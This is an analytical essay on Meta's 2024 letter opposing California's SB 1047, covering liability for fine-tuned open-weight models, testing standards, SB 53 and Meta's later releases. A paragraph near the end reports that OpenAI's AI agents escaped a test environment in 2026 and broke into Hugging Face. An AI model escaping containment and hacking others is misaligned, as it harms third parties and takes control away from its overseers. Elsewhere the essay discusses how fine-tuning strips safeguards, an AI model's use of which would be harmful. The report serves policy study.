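# Meta's 2024 Letter Opposing California's SB 1047

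## The bill and the letter

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a policy vice president and deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, wrote a five-page letter to California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, opposing his Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required companies that build the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release, and would have let the state's attorney general sue companies for violations. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Many technology companies fought the bill, but Meta had a reason that its main rivals lacked. It gave its AI models away for anyone to copy and alter, and the bill would have made the original developer responsible for some of those copies.

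The letter most likely dates from Tuesday 25 June. The fullest press account, the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, is undated and places the letter on "Tuesday". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* puts it in June, and on 2 July Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press story quoting it. The last Tuesday in June 2024 was the 25th, but none of the three reports gives the calendar date, so an earlier Tuesday that month is possible.

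The full letter is hard to find. Reporters quoted only single sentences and phrases, so any other reasoning Sherman gave is missing from the press coverage. The quotations might not all come from one letter, since the Examiner describes a letter to Wiener and the Associated Press describes one "sent to lawmakers". A single letter is more likely, though, because the signatory is the same, the complaints match, and companies routinely copy letters about a bill to the legislators who will vote on it.

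### The bill as it stood in June

By 2024 the leading AI companies had made voluntary safety and testing commitments to the White House and at international meetings in Britain and South Korea, but Congress had passed no law to enforce them. Wiener wanted to make the testing compulsory. According to The Markup, he argued in hearings that nobody could know who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would then face to make a profit. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

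Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, The Markup reported. He amended it substantially on 15 August in response to criticism from the industry. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and ignored how people used them.

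LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill, including one dated 20 June and the next dated 3 July, so the 20 June version was current on 25 June, the date of the letter. The August amendments, which softened the developer's duties and abolished a planned state office, came after the letter and don't show what Sherman was objecting to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) is a much better guide. In this analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the committee's staff printed the bill as the committee proposed to amend it. The 20 June version very probably followed that wording, and the account below relies on it.

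Sherman may have drafted some of the letter against the previous version of the bill, dated 5 June. That version had a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The committee removed the exemption, partly because it required developers to judge a model that did not yet exist. None of the published quotations from the letter includes a section number, so they do not show which version Sherman used.

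Almost every duty in the bill depended on the term *covered model*. Until 2027 this meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Committee staff estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth as many operations, and ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* reported that as of July no existing model had reached the cost threshold. The bill was therefore aimed at models not yet built. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the number of operations by regulation. Apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation, only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

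The bill was concerned with *critical harms*. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on the same scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information a model supplied did not count if the public could already get that information elsewhere.

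Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a *safety and security protocol* and put senior staff in charge of making sure employees followed it. The protocol had to identify specific tests and the results that would provide "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives (roughly, copies and modified versions) posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The tests had to account for what other people might do to the model after training, and the developer had to describe the tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them.

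Before using or releasing the finished model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and install reasonable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited release. Each year a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Frontier Model Division. From 2028 the company would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

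The developer also had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Open-source programmers had worried that they would have to build a kill switch into anything they published, and the committee offered that limit in response. The shutdown duty did not cover a modified copy running on someone else's computer, though the protocol still did.

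The attorney general would enforce the bill, which gave private citizens no right to sue AI companies, according to *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, a San Francisco Chronicle story republished by GovTech. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, damages on behalf of people harmed, a full shutdown or the deletion of a model, but only if harm had occurred or public safety was under imminent threat. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those limits come to at least $10 million and $30 million. These clauses were still unsettled in June because Wiener had promised to rework them with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

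The rest of the bill had less to do with Meta's complaints. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, given legal protection to employees who reported violations, and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower provisions in their long letters to lawmakers.

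### Llama and Meta's stake in the bill

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their leading models private and sold access over the internet. Meta instead published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could download Llama, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Llama had more than 300 million downloads by August 2024, according to The Markup.

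Models released in this way are *open-weight*. Meta and most critics of the bill called them "open source", a phrase that many programmers reserve for releases with fewer restrictions and more of the underlying material, such as the data and code used in training. The bill defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and that people may freely modify and redistribute. In the dispute over SB 1047, "open-weight" and "open source" generally referred to the same models.

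Meta could afford to give its models away because it earned its money from advertising. In a July 2024 manifesto reported by Time, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open-source AI would spread the technology's benefits widely and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Time also called the manifesto a shrewd political move, and noted that AI safety researchers blamed open releases for harms such as deepfakes and feared worse from stronger models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many startups built on open-weight models because they could not afford to train their own. Critics of the bill worried that the added liability would persuade companies like Meta to stop releasing such models.

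That worry depended on how the bill dealt with changes made to a model after its release. The most common change is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model on additional data. A hospital might fine-tune Llama on medical questions to get better answers. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, so that it answers requests its developer had trained it to refuse.

The bill classed exact copies of a covered model, and most altered copies, as *covered model derivatives*. These included copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned using up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning above that threshold created a new covered model, and whoever did it became the new model's developer, with all of a developer's duties. Otherwise, the original company remained responsible. Its protocol had to give reasonable assurance about both the model it had trained and any derivatives,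 and it could not release the model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm.

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how customers use it, restrict how they modify it and cut them off. Meta could do very little of this once it had published a model's weights. No Llama model had reached the bill's thresholds when Sherman wrote, so Meta faced no immediate duty under it. But Meta risked losing the freedom to release later, larger versions of Llama on the same terms.

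### Sherman's objections and Wiener's reply

Sherman began by writing that Meta shared Wiener's aim of "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models" but had "significant concerns" about the bill. In passages quoted by the Washington Examiner, he objected that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and created a duty to meet standards that did not exist. He said that no benchmarks were available for the bill's safety testing, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. He also argued that the bill would close off an important way for small businesses and startups to compete. The Chronicle's story in GovTech quoted his objection to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", which its reporter explained as an objection to holding developers liable for other people's use of their technology. The Markup quoted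 his prediction that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". In a sentence quoted by the Associated Press and ABC News, he added that SB 1047 would make AI less safe and "introduce regulatory fragmentation", presumably meaning different rules in different places.

The Washington Examiner's opening sentence, as worded, attributes to Zuckerberg the claim that lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology, but the story does not show whether the phrase comes from Sherman's letter. The Examiner also called the letter a marked departure for Meta and the first time the company had publicly opposed AI regulation at the state level, but it did not survey Meta's earlier positions to support this. The tone had changed, though. The Chronicle's reporter contrasted the letter with the previous year, when Zuckerberg and other technology executives had gone to Congress to discuss regulating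 AI and some had asked for rules.

Wiener said in a statement the same day that he was "grateful" for the feedback and would keep talking to people on all sides, but he warned that some in the technology industry opposed every form of AI regulation, "no matter how limited or narrow". He said of the bill, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both claims were largely true of the June text, since very few startups could spend $100 million on computing for a single model and no clause prohibited the release of weights as such. But Sherman was concerned about startups that built their products on models like Llama. Even if the bill never applied to them, they could lose their supply of models if Meta decided that publishing its next one carried too much legal risk.

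## The argument about open-source models

Sherman's complaint about startups was the last step in a longer argument, and the published quotations contain only parts of it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee filled in most of the rest in Understanding AI in July 2024, after a week of talking to supporters and critics of the bill. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them.
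2. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards.
3. SB 1047 made the original developer answer for many of these modified copies.
4. A cautious company would therefore stop publishing the weights of its largest models.
5. Startups and researchers who rely on such models would lose them.

The complaint about startups is certainly in the letter, since the Washington Examiner quoted it. Two other parts of the argument are known mainly from reporters' paraphrases. The San Francisco Chronicle's story in GovTech reports the objection to liability for other people's uses, and The Markup reports the warning that the bill would discourage releases like Llama. None of the quotations include the points about recall and fine-tuning. Lee supplied the substance of both, explained why a company's lawyers would tell it to stop, and added researchers to those who would lose out.

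### Recall and the shutdown duty

Nobody disputed that published weights cannot be recalled. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter on AI and supported the bill, counted this against open release, arguing in *Guide to SB 1047* in August 2024 that no one could shut down every copy of an open model that proved dangerous. Opponents worried instead about the bill's shutdown requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that it would impede open-sourcing, in a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

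Wiener had denied this before Meta wrote to him. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) explained on 20 May that the shutdown duty applied only while the developer possessed the model and ended once the developer open-sourced it. The bill's wording was looser at the time, since it referred to computers in the custody of "a person". Amendments on 5 June narrowed this to the original developer and operators of computing clusters. The Chamber still found the exceptions hard to interpret, and later that month the committee replaced them with the limit to derivatives "controlled by a developer".

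The limit was therefore in the bill before Sherman's letter, and none of his published sentences mentions shutdown. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied the same words to the covered model itself. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that copies other people run from released weights are outside the developer's control. Mowshowitz fairly called this a special exemption for open models from a safety requirement that closed models had to meet. Meta's legal difficulty came from the separate duties on derivatives.

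### Responsibility for modified copies

The best evidence for Meta's case came from the committee that was strengthening the bill. Its staff cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Unconfirmed leaks suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with computing power equal to nearly a third of the threshold for a covered model. The staff considered whether a developer could guarantee safety across that range and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Their remedy was to let the new Frontier Model Division change the fine-tuning threshold from 2027.

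Still, the bill asked for reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may stop a model refusing requests for help with a weapon, but it won't teach the model weapons science it never learned. A developer could remove the safeguards itself before release and test the model without them. If the model gave no meaningful help towards a catastrophe, the ease of fine-tuning would matter much less. Meta's problem would be acute only if the model was dangerous without its safeguards, or if the tests were inconclusive.

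The point at which responsibility passed to the fine-tuner changed several times. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces the changes of 5 June, and the committee's analysis and the final bill contain the rest.

| Version | Relation to the letter | When the fine-tuner took over responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Before | Never, however extensive the fine-tuning |
| 5 June | Before | Above 25 percent of the original model's training operations |
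| 20 June | Probably five days before | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August, final | After | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they also cost more than $10 million |

The May rule was seriously defective because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, it could have made a company that released weights liable for what was in effect someone else's new model, built on its own. Wiener had fixed this by the time Sherman wrote. The committee's fixed number also helped developers of very large models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a 25 percent threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than eight times the new one.

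The August amendments added the $10 million condition. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for the open-source community, because nobody who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have any duties as a developer. The condition did protect people who adapted models, but it didn't protect Meta, since adding a second condition could only delay the transfer of responsibility away from the original developer.

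Another August change helped Meta more. Harm now counted only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or "materially enabled" it. According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the malicious actor could have done the same harm without the model. If so, Meta would not be liable. If the harm had depended on a modified Llama, Meta would have to defend the care it took before release. It could not have used Llama's licence to pass liability on to users, because the final bill voided such contract terms.

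Both sides compared AI companies to carmakers. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told the Chronicle that AI companies should be treated like a car company whose seat belts fail, since the maker of a defective car is liable for injuries and the driver isn't. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the bill to making carmakers pay for "every accident caused by a driver who's modified their car". Banafa assumed that the fault was there when the product left the factory, while Midha assumed that the customer introduced it. Midha's "every accident" also overstates the scope of a bill about mass casualties and $500 million losses. A safeguard that a stranger can remove cheaply falls between the two cases. The bill treated the removal as foreseeable and required the developer to test for it.

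### Llama 3.1 and a larger successor

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a month after the letter. The largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This was 38 percent of the bill's threshold of 10^26, so the bill would not have covered the most powerful open-weight model at the time.

A successor trained with three times the computing power would have used 1.14 × 10^26 operations. Whether the bill covered it would then have depended on the price of computing. Lee put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, so the successor would have cost about $114 million and been covered. But Mowshowitz also cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that put the cost of the same number of operations at $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. At the $70 million rate, the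 successor would have cost about $80 million and would not have been covered.

Suppose that Meta trained the successor at Lee's price, so that the bill covered it, and then published the weights. One company spends $9 million on fine-tuning it and another spends $11 million. Under the August amendment, Meta would remain responsible for both copies, because at the same price the two sums buy only 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations, far short of the required 3 × 10^25. A fine-tuner would have had to spend about $30 million to become responsible for its own copy. Short summaries that gave only the dollar figure, including one of Mowshowitz's, suggested that the company spending $11 million would be responsible for its copy. They made the rule look more favorable to Meta than it was, although Mowshowitz stated both conditions further down.

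The bill calculated the cost of fine-tuning from computing prices on the date it began, so the two cases have different outcomes once computing becomes cheaper. At a third of Lee's price, $11 million buys 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and the company that spends it becomes the developer of a new covered model. Meta remains responsible for the $9 million copy, which uses 2.7 × 10^25. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027, after which the dollar threshold alone would have decided most cases.

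The final bill also had a drafting problem. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Taken literally, this excludes the $9 million copy, along with nearly every cheap fine-tune that strips out safeguards. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend that. The *Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version, and Mowshowitz understood cheap fine-tunes to remain the original developer's responsibility. A court might well have agreed with them, but Meta's lawyers could have argued for the literal reading. Even under that reading, Meta's safety protocol for the original model would have had to address the risks of later modification.

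### Whether Meta would have stopped releasing weights

Wiener replied to Meta that the bill did not ban open-sourcing, and he had written in May that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements. The sponsors' question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, added that a developer could open-source even a covered model, as long as it conducted safety tests and reached a reasonable judgement on the results. Whether a developer could publish a covered model therefore depended on the test results, and Lee's argument was about whether a company could ever be confident that its model and all the modified copies were safe enough under the bill.

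Lee gave the example of a future Llama that criminals use in a cyberattack costing more than $500 million. The same model might also help thousands of organisations find and repair weaknesses, making the internet safer overall. Lee thought it was unclear whether a court would let Meta weigh that benefit against the harm. He wrote that people can turn trucks into bombs, but that truck makers might find it impossible to obey a law requiring them to certify that nobody would do so. Mozilla and two other open-source organisations made a similar point about word processors and ransom notes. Lee expected that company lawyers facing an uncertain law and a large potential loss would recommend the safe course of keeping the weights private.

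This is a plausible account of how companies behave. Meta charged nothing for Llama downloads, so it had little direct revenue to weigh against the legal risk. The civil penalty alone would probably not have deterred it, since 10 percent of the successor's computing cost is only about $11 million, but damages after a catastrophe could have been much larger. However, Meta was predicting its own conduct and had an obvious interest in legislators believing the prediction, which nobody outside the company could check.

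Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supported the bill, argued that it would make open models safer and so lead more people to use them. On this view, a cautious hospital or bank might prefer an open model whose maker had to publish its safety plan. That could be true of the models companies kept releasing, but it does not address the ones they might withhold.

Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might stop some releases, but told Lee that this would be "a sign that they should have been stopped". In his August guide, he described such a case as one where a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophe and its developer cannot publish the weights while taking reasonable care. He added that existing law would already expose such a developer to negligence lawsuits, so publishing would be unwise with or without SB 1047.

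This answer is a good one for models that really are dangerous. Lee accepted it for risks to human survival but thought the logic weaker for ordinary crime. The answer is also weaker for models that are probably safe but hard to prove safe, which a nervous legal department would hold back by mistake. How much that matters depends on how likely the catastrophes are. Someone who thinks they are likely will accept losing several harmless models to stop one dangerous one. Lee noted that Dan Hendrycks, who headed the bill's most important sponsor, put the chance that powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence at 80 percent. Most of Meta's allies thought the chance was far lower.

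Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Sherman that open models helped startups. At a July event where Wiener also spoke, she said open models let more small players bring ideas to market. But the loss to startups would have been limited, because every open model that existed in 2024 would have remained available, as would later ones below the thresholds. Lee feared a divided market in which the strongest models were closed and the open ones were much weaker. He also saw that the bill might have little effect if companies learned to build leading models for under $100 million. Mowshowitz doubted that academics would lose much, because the largest models were already so expensive to run that most academic research used smaller ones.

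### Releases since the veto

The veto removed the legal threat Meta had described, but the company still became more selective about open releases. In April 2025 it published the weights of two Llama 4 models but held back Behemoth, the largest model it had announced with them. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. By 2026 its leading models, now called Muse Spark, were closed. When Meta released version 1.3 that September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

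Meta then changed course again. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Meta released a small model the same day, Muse Glimmer, which had 30 billion parameters according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it released a much larger one, Muse Spark Open. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reported that this model had 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and that Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model to date.

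Meta's retreat shows that it had reasons unrelated to SB 1047 for withholding weights. The bill could still have done harm by adding a legal risk to those reasons. Meta also faced other regulation in these years. Constantin pointed out that the European Union's AI Act has an exemption for open-source models that does not cover frontier models.

Meta's return to open weights is not a clean test either, because the bill might not have covered Muse Spark Open. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, and a model with 42 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. This is only a rough guide because later stages of training add to the total, but Muse Spark Open could well fall below the threshold. Meta also told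 reporters that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. So Meta can test a large open model and decide to publish it, but it did so by its own standards, without a California attorney general able to challenge the result.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, made the boldest forecast about open models. He predicted in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese open-weight models took the lead anyway. This doesn't refute Stoica, because his forecast assumed the bill would become law, but it does show that the bill wasn't needed to produce the result. Chinese developers already had three of the top six open models when he spoke, by a ranking method he had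 helped devise. If Newsom had signed the bill, the Chinese lead would have looked like proof that Stoica was right. Events since 2024 cannot settle whether the law would have widened the gap by keeping Meta or another American company from publishing a competitive model.

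## The arguments about testing standards and California's economy

Sherman also objected that SB 1047 created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". That phrase can support three claims: that no agreed tests for catastrophic risks existed in 2024, that nobody could write them before the bill took effect, and that a legal duty to test should wait until somebody had. In the published sentences, Sherman states only the first, adding that industry and governments were working on the problem together but giving no completion date. The third is implied, because missing tests are a reason to reject a testing law only if the tests should come first.

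### The state of testing in 2024

Sherman's view of the state of the science had good support. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, made the same point in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped" and wrote that developers had no standardised way to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. She urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised her stand and joined the opposition on the same ground.

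In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models. This is weak evidence against Sherman's argument, because the draft appeared in July, after Meta's letter, and Wiener himself described it as discussing best practices, which fall short of an agreed test with a pass mark.

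Wiener's stronger answer was that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, that they would do this kind of testing. Meta signed the Seoul promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024, a month before Sherman's letter, so it evidently thought it could do something useful without agreed benchmarks.

Signing the commitments was still consistent with opposing the bill. A company can drop a voluntary test that turns out to be useless, but under a legal duty it may have to defend its choice of tests in court after a disaster. That is a good reason to word the duty carefully, but a weaker reason to have no duty at all. Wiener told Lofgren that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all". He was exaggerating, but neither Lofgren's letter nor the published parts of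 Sherman's specified how good the standards would have to be before legislators could pass a law.

### What the bill required

Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms "to adhere to" guidance from industry and NIST. The California Legislature's final text is milder, saying that a developer "shall consider" such guidance. An earlier version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, referred developers to the standards of standard-setting bodies, so some of the criticism may have originated with that wording.

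Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explained that the bill set high-level requirements and left each company to design the details of its own safety protocol. Developers would therefore have chosen their own tests. Meta's main difficulty was that it could not know in advance whether a court would accept the tests it had chosen, not that it might fail an official test that did not yet exist.

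That difficulty was greatest under the June text, because Meta would have had to choose its tests and pass marks before training began, using methods that researchers were still working out. The August amendments addressed this by requiring developers to record their specific tests before release rather than before training, because, as Calvin acknowledged, testing is iterative and a company may not be able to specify it at the start.

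The same amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Brookings thought that misleading criticism had probably contributed to the change. Opponents had said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, although the bill expressly stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Sherman's published sentences don't repeat the opponents' false claim. Brookings expected the new wording to produce less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, since courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries.

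Courts are used to applying reasonable care where no technical standard exists. The final bill listed what they should look at:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

Suppose Meta tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, found that it helped little, and published the weights, and criminals then used the model for a kind of attack Meta had not tested. If other leading developers routinely tested for that kind of attack, Meta's protocol would look inferior. If none did, Meta would have a good but not certain defence, because the bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". Meta could not have known the outcome when it released the model. Brookings pointed out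 that ordinary negligence law already left AI developers with the same uncertainty, but the bill would have added a state enforcer and penalties tied to the cost of training.

The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury from the yearly certification. The startup accelerator Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. According to Brookings, perjury in California requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been perjury. The final bill kept a signed statement of compliance, backed by civil penalties. The statement had to assess the risk that the company's protocol might not be enough, so the company could admit that its tests were uncertain without breaking the law.

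Dropping the Frontier Model Division did less to address Meta's objection. According to Calvin's overview, the existing Government Operations Agency would take over issuing safety guidance, so the state would still have had to produce guidance that did not yet exist. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) listed adherence to NIST standards as part of reasonable care, but the final text only required developers to consider NIST's guidance. A late change made the lack of standards more pressing by moving the start of yearly outside audits from 2028 to 2026, which gave auditors less time to work out how to judge a safety protocol.

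### Meta's own tests

Meta has since written tests of the kind that Sherman said were missing. It published its first safety framework in February 2025 and a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026. The current version covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. It applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same number as in SB 1047, and to other models likely to be unusually capable in one of these areas.

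The cyber tests begin with simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. If the model reaches a 75 percent success rate in any category, with ten attempts at each exercise, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not release it until it has completed harder tests. In one of these, the model must break into a realistic company network without setting off the standard defences. If it succeeds, Meta confirms the high-risk rating and will release the model only with safeguards that bring the risk back down. For biological weapons, one example Meta gives of a condition for releasing a high-risk model is that it must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers try to trick it.

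Meta also commits to fine-tuning a model on dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to estimate the most help an outsider could get from it on those subjects. SB 1047 would have required much the same test.

Some of these methods came out soon after Sherman's letter. Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises that Meta gives as an example in its framework, was released in August 2024. Other methods are still immature. Meta calls evaluating AI models "a nascent science", does not apply a fixed set of tests to every model, and says that its work on loss of control needs more research. So Sherman's description of the science was fair in 2024 and is still partly true. But Meta now tests its models and bases release decisions on the results, which weakens the argument that a duty to test had to wait for the science to mature.

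Meta sets its own thresholds, however, and can change them. In 2025 its policy was not to release a high-risk model and to stop developing one that posed a critical risk. The 2026 version allows Meta to release the former and keep developing the latter if it has put sufficient safeguards in place and checked them. Meta also broadened the high-risk category to include models that contribute substantially to a catastrophe, where before a model had to be essential to one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies, including Meta, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under SB 1047 a court could have compared Meta's policy with the others.

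### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. According to an analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests against them, uses outside evaluators and takes account of existing standards. If the company revises the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

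SB 53 avoids Sherman's objection about missing standards more than it answers it, because it lets each company write its own. But the law doesn't set a bar for how good the company's tests must be. Under SB 1047, Meta could have followed its protocol and still lost in court because the protocol was careless, whereas under SB 53 it complies by keeping its published promises and describing them honestly. The act imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office, so Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* goes too far in suggesting that SB 53 creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

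Enforcement of SB 53 is also light. In response to opponents, the legislature dropped a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on whistleblowers, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions.

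In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve actual injury or other serious harm. SB 1047 might have covered the hack, because it would have required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

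Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so the law requires companies to disclose what they know while the state learns. They also conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. California enacted SB 53 before testing standards were complete, and they remain incomplete more than two years after Sherman's letter.

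### Small businesses and companies leaving California

Sherman's economic claims about innovation in California and the prospects of small businesses were less specific. According to the Chronicle's story in GovTech, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both said the bill would push companies out of the state. The published quotations from the letter include neither a cost estimate nor the name of any company that planned to leave.

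The bill would have had little direct effect on small businesses because few could have reached its cost thresholds. The law firm Morgan Lewis thought the bill was unlikely to affect AI startups in the near term, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

The Chronicle reported that Carlos Gaitan, who ran a small San Diego weather-forecasting firm called Benchmark Labs, feared the bill would apply to his models as they grew. If an arsonist used one of his forecasts to start a fire, he said, "I would be liable for that." Such liability was very unlikely, because his firm would first have had to reach the $100 million threshold, and even then the bill's exception for publicly available information would probably have covered a weather forecast.

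Larger opponents encouraged such fears. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Brookings found that the firm had also misread the definition of a developer, which led it to claim that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of how much the original model cost to train. After the August amendments, an industry coalition still argued, in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), that the bill's effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'". Startups could have been harmed indirectly if the bill had led Meta to stop publishing the models they built on.

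The threat to leave California made little sense as a way to escape the bill. Wiener told Lofgren that the duties applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. The final text defined a developer by what it had trained and did not mention where the developer was based. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have had to comply unless it stopped doing business in California, which Wiener described as the world's fifth-largest economy. If the bill discouraged investment in large models, it would have done so for firms in other states too, which weakens the claim that California in particular would suffer.

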